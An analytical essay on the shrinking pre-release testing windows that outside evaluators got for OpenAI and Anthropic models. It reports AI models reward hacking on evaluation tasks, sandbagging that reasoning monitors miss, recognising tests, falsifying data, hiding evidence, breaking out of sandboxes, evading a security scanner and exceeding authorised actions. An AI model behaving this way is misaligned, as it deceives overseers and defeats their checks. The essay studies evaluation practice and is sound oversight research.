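METR collected its main results after the warning on 12 November, so it had about two days to produce the results in the preliminary report, or about seven if it kept testing until it published the final report on 19 November. The earlier days still helped, because METR could get its software working and study the early checkpoint's failures. But recording "two weeks" for this release would greatly overstate the time METR spent on its published results.

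The delay was also outside METR's control. METR waited five days for the most critical answers and then had to repeat tests because of a bug on OpenAI's side. An evaluator with a short testing window has little time to make up for either problem.

METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, slightly longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which seemed to do worse than METR's, but it could not complete a like-for-like comparison during the assessment. METR did not assess the risk of sabotage inside the company, although it had done so for GPT-5. It said a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer, and did not cite a lack of time.

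Much of METR's argument again relied on OpenAI's written answers. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. A longer test might not have exposed a false statement.

METR then projected from its results that, on pessimistic assumptions, OpenAI's models could reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, still below the level it thought necessary for catastrophe. Its assessment applied to the next six months, unless progress broke sharply from the trend. If such forecasts are reliable, evaluators can reasonably spend less time on releases within the forecast period.

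### GPT-5.5: a week of tests, finished two weeks early

GPT-5.5 fell within the six months covered by METR's forecast, and METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for it. The forecast may be why, or OpenAI may not have offered access. The documented outside test is SecureBio's, which ran from 2 to 9 April 2026 and covered two checkpoints.

SecureBio actively tested GPT-5.5 for seven days, compared with at most 22 days of active testing for GPT-5. OpenAI released the model and published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, 14 days after SecureBio finished. The access window was therefore at least 21 days, compared with 28 for GPT-5.

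Even this isn't a fair test of OpenAI's behaviour, because SecureBio's biology questions take less time to run than METR's agent tasks. SecureBio's results also came early enough for OpenAI to act on them before launch, whereas METR sent its preliminary findings on Codex-Max five days before it published the report.

OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5. The partners used the model for their own work, so their time with it shouldn't count as safety testing, although real use may reveal problems that testers miss.

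### GPT-5.6 Sol: what more days would have changed

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview in June 2026. It gave METR unusually deep access and told METR about incidents inside the company, but METR considered none of its own time-horizon estimates robust.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
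| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. Counting cheating as success raised METR's estimate for Sol by a factor of about 24 or more, compared with a factor of 1.4 for Codex-Max, whose estimate rose from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

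More time would have solved part of this problem. METR thinks that the prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. With a few more weeks, METR could have closed the loopholes, stated the rules more clearly and run the tasks again. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so new attempts without cheating would have helped most there.

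But METR also needed longer tasks. It had written in its Codex-Max report that it had very few tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. To time a task that long, evaluators usually need a skilled person to spend several working days doing it, and they have to finish this work before they get the model. If METR had received Sol a month earlier with the same tasks, it would have had a better estimate up to the limit of those tasks but little idea of the model's abilities beyond it.

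METR also worried about concealment. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents. It said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned not to get caught. METR called this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", since the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

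METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* calls the evaluation inconclusive, which is a fair description of the measurement but not of METR's overall judgement. However, that judgement depended heavily on OpenAI's own figures. More days of testing would have reduced this dependence only if METR's tests had been able to measure the model.

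OpenAI promised fuller results for the broad release. It later wrote that it had put the models through its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before making them generally available.

During this period, part of which apparently overlapped with the preview, OpenAI combined human red-teaming with large-scale automated tests. "Most extensive" could refer to days, staff or computing power, so the phrase can't be turned into a number.

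### GPT-6 Astra: a delayed model and a three-day test

OpenAI's posts give an unusually full timeline for its next flagship model. The timeline begins with *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and later entries come from *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before rollout |
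|---|---|---|
| 6 August | After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concludes that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability | 28 |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces this and pauses work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security rules | 27 |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports that a significant number of workloads remain paused | 16 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra | 6 |
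| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra its first model at the Critical level | 2 |
| 3 September | OpenAI publishes the system card and starts a limited rollout | 0 |

OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such a model needs extra safeguards even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until those safeguards were in place. OpenAI therefore spent much of the next 27 days on engineering, such as isolating test environments, encrypting checkpoints and monitoring the model's actions. Testing was only part of its work in that time.

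On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it "will work with" government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's abilities. If none of them had started by then, they had at most 27 days, or 19 weekdays, before the rollout. Apollo Research had three days to test the model.

For two of those three days, Apollo had high-volume access to a near-final checkpoint with visible reasoning. In one task, Astra helped with simulated research on the welfare of AI models and had the chance to falsify data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause.

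Apollo thus completed 30,000 runs of a single task in three days at most. More runs would have added little, since the standard error on Astra's rate of 0.17 percent is only about 0.04 percentage points. But Apollo still needed to know whether Astra behaved well because it suspected a test, which it said it did in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. To get better evidence, it would have had to design more convincing scenarios, which takes a long time.

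OpenAI gives no access dates in its accounts of UK AISI's alignment and monitoring tests. The institute said it had a "limited amount of testing time", which reduced the depth of its monitoring analysis. It could not finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra when it works as an agent, and it was still running follow-up experiments on another result when OpenAI published the system card.

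UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Its methods included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive its developers. When the instructions more explicitly put the internet off limits, this happened in 2 of 500 attempts. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the follow-up experiments were meant to test whether this suspicion explained its behaviour.

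OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation had produced better results. It placed an off-limits target next to very hard hacking tasks, and Astra never attacked it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards attacked it in 55 percent of attempts. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found about half as many serious violations by Astra as by Sol. Outside testers with little time found a problem that neither test had revealed. This is a good argument for giving them more time, and also evidence that a short outside test can be worthwhile.

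SecureBio tested two checkpoints of Astra and two configurations with safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't give the dates of these tests in its summary. METR had published no evaluation report on Astra by 20 November.

| Model and evaluator | Active testing, at most | First access to release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR | 22 days to preliminary results | 28 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | 10 to 15 days | About 15 days, to METR's published report |
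| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | 7 days | At least 21 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research | 3 days | Undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI | "Limited" | Undisclosed |

The drop from three weeks to three days over 13 months in the middle column is weak evidence of a trend, because only the first two rows compare the same evaluator, and Codex-Max was a smaller step forward than GPT-5. The short test of Astra is still worrying, because one of OpenAI's main outside testers got three days to test a model that OpenAI considered its most dangerous and had already delayed for safety.

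Those days may also have produced less evidence than three days with GPT-5 would have. METR had relied on reasoning traces to judge whether GPT-5 was sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether this method still worked by telling Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the questions Astra failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra didn't hide its sandbagging when OpenAI told it only that someone was monitoring its reasoning. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging if Astra attempted it.

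### GPT-6.1 Astra and the power to stop a release

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after the rollout of GPT-6 Astra began, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October. In internal tests, it had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

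In this case a test changed what the company did, and an outsider can see that without knowing how many days the test took. The same is true of the first Astra decision, when a few days of internal tests led OpenAI to pause work almost overnight. With GPT-4o in 2024, by contrast, OpenAI planned to respond to an alarming result by launching an earlier version, apparently on the same date.

Extra testing days do little good at a company that won't change its plans. Let d be the chance that testing finds a serious problem if there is one, and a the chance that the company then holds the model back. Testing prevents a bad release with probability d × a, and extra days mainly raise d. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company tests for a long time but rarely acts on the results (d = 0.9, a = 0.2), while another tests in a hurry but usually acts on them (d = 0.5, a = 0.9). The first stops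 18 percent of dangerous releases and the second stops 45 percent.

If so, a delay or cancellation is probably better evidence of a company's culture than the length of a test. Cancelling a launch costs money and gives competitors an opening, so a company is unlikely to do it just for show. OpenAI says its stricter security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

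But delays are a poor warning sign for routine use. They happen only when a test finds a problem and the company postpones the release. An on-time release could mean that the model was safe, that the test missed a problem, that the company ignored the result, or that it fixed the problem without needing a delay. During the government institutes' work with OpenAI in 2025, testers reported flaws that could let an attacker take control of a ChatGPT Agent session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A count of delays would miss successful tests like this one.

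More delays may also reflect more dangerous models rather than a more careful company. The length of a delay can be hard to establish. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but its posts about the model don't give the original launch date.

Even a company with a weak safety culture might have slowed Astra in OpenAI's position. OpenAI did so a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when politicians and the press were watching closely, and its framework already required stronger safeguards for a Critical model. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence of a strong safety culture, since OpenAI reportedly made it because of the model's behaviour in tests and gave up a planned public launch, but it came in the same tense period.

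In both cases, OpenAI stopped because of its own tests. There is no sign that it postponed Astra's rollout so that UK AISI could finish its monitoring tests or Apollo could reach a firm conclusion. It did restrict what it released. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported limits on the model's hacking features, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) described a staged rollout, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users. A few days give an outside evaluator little time to finish its work.

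OpenAI has since given outsiders longer access to its internal systems. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, METR reported on 22 October, seven weeks after Astra's release. OpenAI had described the monitoring of Astra's public users as similar to this internal system.

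## Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 5.5: short outside windows at Anthropic

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, every outside test of a Claude model with a published length took about a week or less. Anthropic's known testing windows were short from the start, so they show no fall from months to days like the one the press described at OpenAI. One evaluator, Apollo Research, received Opus 4.6 before the launch but found its time with the model too short to reach any conclusion. It declined to assess the model, largely because the model so often said it might be in a test.

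### The record for each evaluator

| Evaluator | Model | Launch | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Most of the work in "a single week" |
| UK AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Access from 22 September |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 8 days from 13 November |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 3 working days |
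| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | One week |
| Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Reportedly less than a week |
| Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | First checkpoint on 24 January, length of testing undisclosed |

The record starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet because UK AISI and US AISI didn't say how many days they spent testing an earlier model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. They wrote only that they had tested it during a "limited period" before release.

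The sentence miclchen quotes from METR's report mentions a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but doesn't say when the week began. METR posted its results on 4 April 2025, at least five weeks after the launch, so it may have done some of the work after the model was public. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that METR later evaluated Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, but miclchen's list has no testing time for either, and METR's one figure isn't enough to show a trend.

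UK AISI is the only outside tester with testing times on record for three models. It got Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic launched the model the following Monday, which left at most five working days before launch day. For Opus 4.5, the institute had eight days starting on a Thursday, six of them working days. These were calendar days, since eight working days would have ended on launch day, too late for the findings to appear in the system card. For Opus 4.6, it had three working days, half as many as for Opus 4.5.

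UK AISI may have needed less time to test Opus 4.6 than Opus 4.5, because it could presumably reuse much of its test software. Both times, it checked whether Claude would sabotage AI safety research when used inside an AI company, and it found no sabotage by either model. In a statement included in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the institute describes the software, which it built on Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits.

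Three days were also enough for UK AISI to find that Opus 4.6 refused 26 percent of the institute's safety research tasks, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.5, according to its findings in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. But UK AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident it wouldn't get caught. More days would allow more attempts and so help detect rare sabotage, but they wouldn't help much with a model that waits unless the institute could also convince it that nobody was watching.

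UK AISI tested early snapshots (Anthropic's word for checkpoints) of both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It later confirmed that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 seemed to hold for the final model too. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic made that judgement itself, after finding that the released version talked somewhat more about being in a test but showed no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour.

CAISI had one week for biology tests on each of the two Opus models, though the week for Opus 4.5 may have included only two or three days of red-teaming. It also had a week, possibly the same one, to test the hacking skills of Opus 4.6. It gave the model hundreds of challenges and had it help specialists with real hacking tasks. This testing revealed previously unknown vulnerabilities in open and closed source software, so a week was long enough to find something serious.

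### Apollo Research's decision on Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, 12 days after the first checkpoint and 10 days after the second. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than the gap between receiving the checkpoints and the launch.

In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment (blatant pursuit of aims that Anthropic had not intended). But the model frequently said that it might be in a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, the testing should not be treated as evidence for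 or against the model's alignment.

A company or journalist could still write that Apollo had tested Opus 4.6 before release and found no egregious misalignment. That would be true, but readers would think the model had passed. The length of access is also misleading, because Apollo had longer with Opus 4.6 (12 days) than with Sonnet 4.5 (reportedly "less than a week") but reported results for Sonnet and none for Opus.

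*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on LessWrong, complains that Anthropic buried Apollo's lack of a result "as a procedural footnote when it should be a flashing alarm". Calling it a footnote is a little unfair, since Anthropic gave Apollo's summary its own section and opened it by admitting that the work "did not yield conclusive results". But the point about the alarm is more important, and the missing result does not seem to have affected the launch. The summary leaves out whether Apollo asked for more time, whether Anthropic offered to wait, and how long the further experiments would have taken, so outsiders can't tell whether a two-week delay would have been enough.

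Apollo at least made the gap visible by declining. An evaluator that wanted to keep a developer's goodwill could have published its preliminary findings with a mild caveat, which would have made the system card look more complete.

### Why evaluation awareness makes testing slower

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of behaviour, in which the evaluator gives the model a staged chance to misbehave, such as by deleting incriminating files, and watches what it does. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Tests of ability are less affected, because completing a task shows that the model can do it, whether or not it recognised the test. The model could still sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform.

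Apollo had already run into this problem with Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic still considered its models safe, but called their awareness of testing an "urgent sign that our evaluation scenarios need to be made more realistic".

A test can provide much less evidence when the model suspects the situation is staged. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 describes 100 staged temptations in which the model never misbehaved, but it voiced suspicion that it was being tested more than 80 percent of the time. If all 100 cases count, the result rules out a true failure rate above about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Counting only the 20 or so cases without voiced suspicion raises that limit to about 14 percent.

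As with GPT-6 Astra, extra attempts add little if the model keeps suspecting a test. The evaluator has to write a more convincing scenario, check whether the model still suspects a test, then revise the scenario and try again. These checks require the model, so an evaluator can't finish this work before getting access. Extra staff can't speed it up much because each revision depends on the previous result.

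Finding out whether a model believes a scenario is real also takes work, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. UK AISI measured both whether the model recognised tests and whether it said so.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single interaction as a test when asked | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks the test out of a pair of conversations (50% by guessing) | 72% | 80% |

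The last two rows show that Opus 4.6 had become better at recognising tests. An evaluator who looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that the tests had become more convincing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi predicts that future Opus models will keep recognising more tests and mentioning it less. If so, evaluators will have to run a separate experiment on test awareness before they can interpret their main results.

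UK AISI's 2.3 percent seems to conflict with the high levels of voiced awareness that Apollo saw in the same model a few days before launch. The two organisations used different scenarios and possibly different checkpoints. UK AISI had also worked on making its tests realistic before it received Opus 4.6. For the previous Opus, it had built imitation coding sessions that models struggled to distinguish from real ones, at least on harmless tasks. This may be why UK AISI got usable results in three working days, while Apollo would have needed to develop new experiments first. But UK AISI cautioned that the model might behave differently if it had a real chance to commit sabotage.

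Another approach is to directly reduce the model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for patterns in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that seemed to represent ideas such as fiction or testing, then suppressed them while the model worked through the 100 temptations again. The model voiced suspicion less often whichever of these patterns Anthropic suppressed. With some of them suppressed, it began to misbehave, at most 8 to 9 percent of the time. It never misbehaved when Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen patterns instead, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the effect. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11 percent of the time without any suppression.

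The effect varied between tests. In 50 scenarios with a temptation to sabotage research, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's normal rate was over 40 percent. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it was also better behaved than its predecessor. Anthropic could not rule out that some of the suppressed patterns combined awareness of tests with a sense of right and wrong. In that case, suppressing them would make the model behave worse whether or not it recognised the test.

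An outside evaluator with black-box access can't run this experiment, so evaluation awareness increases the need for both time and deeper access.

### How much testing Anthropic did itself

Anthropic called its safety evaluation of Opus 4.6 the most comprehensive it had attempted. It tested several snapshots from throughout training as well as the release candidate, so the evaluation must have lasted much longer than UK AISI's three days.

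Much of the testing was automated. In Anthropic's main audit of Opus 4.6, a version of Opus 4.5 that would answer any request generated situations, questioned the new model and scored its behaviour. It used each of about 770 starting instructions three times, producing roughly 2,400 investigations, compared with about 1,800 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic also ran open-ended audits of Opus 4.6, in which 20 AI auditors worked in parallel and another model used their findings to propose 20 new lines of inquiry. This process repeated about 50 times.

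Some of the slower tests involving people grew too. Anthropic had one biosecurity expert question Opus 4.5 about biological weapons over two days, and used more than a dozen experts for Opus 4.6. In another test, 20 biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours over three days planning novel biological work, some with the model's help and others with only the internet. The group with the model scored about twice as high, although the graders didn't broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

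Because the human tests took so long, Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot and relied on automated scores to argue that the results applied to the released model. In the trials on reconstructing a virus, participants had two days with Opus 4, four with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that the different time limits may explain some of the difference in scores.

By these counts, Anthropic's internal testing grew between the two Opus models while UK AISI's working time halved. The length of the outside testing windows alone would not show this internal growth. However, the growth is in the number of investigations and experts, so internal testing may not have taken more days.

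The system cards also grew, but their length is a poor guide. The Sonnet 4.5 card had 148 pages, according to Meditations on Digital Minds' *Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5*. The Opus 4.5 card had 153 and the Opus 4.6 card had 213. The two Opus cards devote 22 and 30 pages to general capabilities such as mathematics and programming, a section that Anthropic had left out of its previous five cards. Without those pages, the Opus 4.5 card would be shorter than Sonnet 4.5's.

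Anthropic's staff were also sometimes short of time, even with long internal testing. They left out 3 of 40 public hacking challenges because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". They also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, and that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand.

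Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It said that its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and that it had found no evidence of such goals. The second reason is partly circular, because the model had helped to maintain some of the tests Anthropic relied on. Outside testing is the obvious way to get independent evidence, but Apollo had produced no assessment and UK AISI had spent three days looking at one kind of sabotage.

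Anthropic's tests were limited by their difficulty as well as by time. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the scores Anthropic had set for ruling out that it could do the whole job of a junior AI researcher, so running the same tests for another month would not have helped. Anthropic instead relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi accuses the company of proceeding "on the basis of vibes" and worries about how much of the evaluation is now automated. In the second part of the review, thezvi still thinks Anthropic was right to release the model, but says that its process "is breaking down" and is not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

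### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic has been fairly open that some outside tests were rushed. In the system card for Sonnet 4.5, it describes its outside testers' "very rapid turnaround" and the "fairly short notice" on which they sent their first findings. This explains why the testers had little time, but not why Anthropic gave them so little notice, and neither phrase refers to an obstacle outside the company's control.

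For Opus 4.6, Anthropic emphasised the difficulty of the problem. After Apollo's summary, it wrote that it remained interested in testing with Apollo and others, and in working with outsiders on "the difficult work of navigating evaluation awareness". Apollo's summary mentions both evaluation awareness and the time needed to deal with it. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. If the tests are inadequate, evaluators need better methods, which they could develop between launches, whereas Anthropic could fix a window that is too short by sharing the model earlier or launching it later.

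Anthropic also refers to development timelines that "remain compressed". It says this while warning about relying on a model's help with its own tests and doesn't give it as a reason for short outside windows, but the same pressure would probably affect both. Charnock and colleagues suggest a more practical reason that any developer might have. Outside access requires staff to set up safeguards and answer questions, and the people with the right experience may be busy. A dedicated contact person for evaluators could reduce this work, as could agreed standards that leave less to negotiate each time.

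None of these reasons shows that Anthropic had become less careful since early 2025. The clearest decline is in UK AISI's testing time, which fell from about six working days to three, and software built for the earlier test may explain it. The weakness is more that Anthropic's models became harder to test while its known windows for outside testing stayed at about a week. An evaluator could probably answer more questions in a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than in a week with a model that often recognises tests and seldom says so.

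### Claude Mythos Preview and the models after it

The online profile *METR* says that METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview before its release. METR gave a pre-release snapshot an unpublished machine-learning task, so the model couldn't have looked up the answer. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, build and test what the model discovered. METR also found that the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions.

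The profile gives no dates for this work, so it can't be compared with METR's week on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Anthropic entries in miclchen's list stop at Opus 4.6, so the series has no data yet on the windows for Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. These shouldn't count as short windows, or as windows that Anthropic has refused to disclose, until someone has checked each model's system card and the evaluators' own reports.

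METR's access window may soon be hard to define. Its researchers received employee-level access at Anthropic in October 2026, so their access to a future Claude model may not start on a specific day.

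## Use inside the company before release, and updates after it

All the testing windows described so far end on the day a model becomes public. By then, the developer's staff may have used the model for weeks on the company's own code and computers. After release, the developer may retrain the model and keep the same name. A count of days before public release leaves out both periods.

### Why release day is too late for some risks

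In January 2025, METR argued that testing before release suits ordinary products better than it suits AI. Crash-testing cars before they are sold works because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can cause harm before it goes on sale, including to people who have never used it. Thieves could steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Employees could secretly misuse it. While staff use it, or even during training, a model working as an agent could also pursue aims its developer didn't intend, for instance by sabotaging research.

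These risks all start before launch, but at different times. Staff can misuse a model from the day they get access. Theft becomes possible as soon as the weights exist, and METR points out that stopping training doesn't remove this risk. A company can end public misuse by taking the model offline, but it can't get stolen weights back. If outsiders test a model for ninety days while staff are already using it, the tests come too late to prevent harm from the first weeks of internal use.

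A long wait before launch also has a drawback, because during three months of careful testing the company may be the only one that knows what the model can do. METR worried about companies that develop models in secret and announce them only at release, because the public then bears a risk it doesn't know about.

METR wanted developers to keep testing models before release, calling this "likely a necessary measure" against dangers such as customers using a model for cybercrime. It also wanted them to forecast a model's abilities before training it, secure the weights, monitor internal agents and be more open about unreleased models. At a minimum, it wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely inside the company.

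METR based this argument on how AI companies work and cited no incidents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the model had misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI had paused access to it.

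One incident happened during an internal test in which the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The test used a public benchmark whose instructions tell participants to submit results to a public GitHub page, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. This model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted the results.

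OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. The harm was slight, but an unreleased model had acted outside the company, and OpenAI couldn't undo the effects.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. OpenAI says each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the overall result is something nobody would approve. Its older tests and controls mostly dealt with shorter tasks and single actions, so running the same tests for more days would probably have missed these problems.

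During the pause, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop the session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The evidence is modest because OpenAI gives no figures and notes that the model didn't always attempt the same thing in a replay.

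OpenAI restored limited access "several weeks" before 20 July and reports no serious circumvention since. It doesn't say when internal use began, when it was paused or exactly when it resumed, so outsiders can't calculate how long the pause lasted or how many days of testing came before it. They can't calculate the access window either, because the model had no release date. If OpenAI releases the model, a count of days before launch would include the weeks when it was getting around its restrictions.

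A month later, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

### One day of review for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published better dates for Claude Mythos Preview. With earlier models, staff could use a checkpoint as soon as it did well enough on tests run during training. Mythos Preview improved so much in training that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely as an agent.

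Only a small group had access to the model during the review. A team ran about a dozen kinds of checks in parallel, including automated audits, tests for sandbagging and a replay of one week of real coding requests from staff. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Research leaders approved internal use, which began on 24 February 2026.

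Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test job, it shut down similar jobs for all users. Another version posted an employee's code on a public page. In rare cases, the model broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic says the review caught none of the most concerning behaviour, and that when it first deployed these versions, it did not know how much risk they posed. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology calls this an important detail that others had overlooked.

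One day of testing seems far too short, and Anthropic agrees that it encouraged the team to focus on blatant failures. But Anthropic also gives other reasons. Its automated auditor cannot easily simulate very long working sessions, and only a small group had access, so the model was given fewer kinds of task. The worst behaviour was also rare, with attempts to hide rule-breaking appearing in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. Even at exactly 1 in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95 percent chance of seeing one case, since 0.99999^300,000 is about 0.05.

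Anthropic's main automated audit of a model has 2,300 sessions. At the same rate, it would have about a 2 percent chance of finding even one case. The audit should do better because its scenarios are meant to provoke misbehaviour, but a few more weeks of the same checks could still have found nothing. Internal use produced enough interactions to reveal the problem, but it also let the problem happen on real systems.

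Some of the problems occurred during training, before testers had a finished checkpoint to examine, so even a much longer review would have come too late to prevent them. In about 0.01 percent of training episodes, the model got around network restrictions and reached the internet to download data that let it take shortcuts.

On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity. Some outside pilot users had already tried earlier versions, and government organisations and other outside groups also tested the model. Anthropic decided against making it generally available, so a period measured up to general release has no end date for this model.

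The 24 hours cover only the dedicated check between having a usable checkpoint and letting staff use it widely. Anthropic also ran audits throughout training.

### One model with three testing times

The following example uses invented dates. A developer runs its first safety test on a model on the day its staff start using it.

| Event | Date | Days since the first safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using the model | 1 March | 0 |
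| Selected customers get a preview | 31 March | 30 |
| The model becomes generally available | 30 May | 90 |

The testing time is zero days for the risk of an agent damaging the company's own systems, 30 days for misuse by customers in the preview, and 90 days for misuse by other customers. The average of the three is 40 days, which doesn't match any of them.

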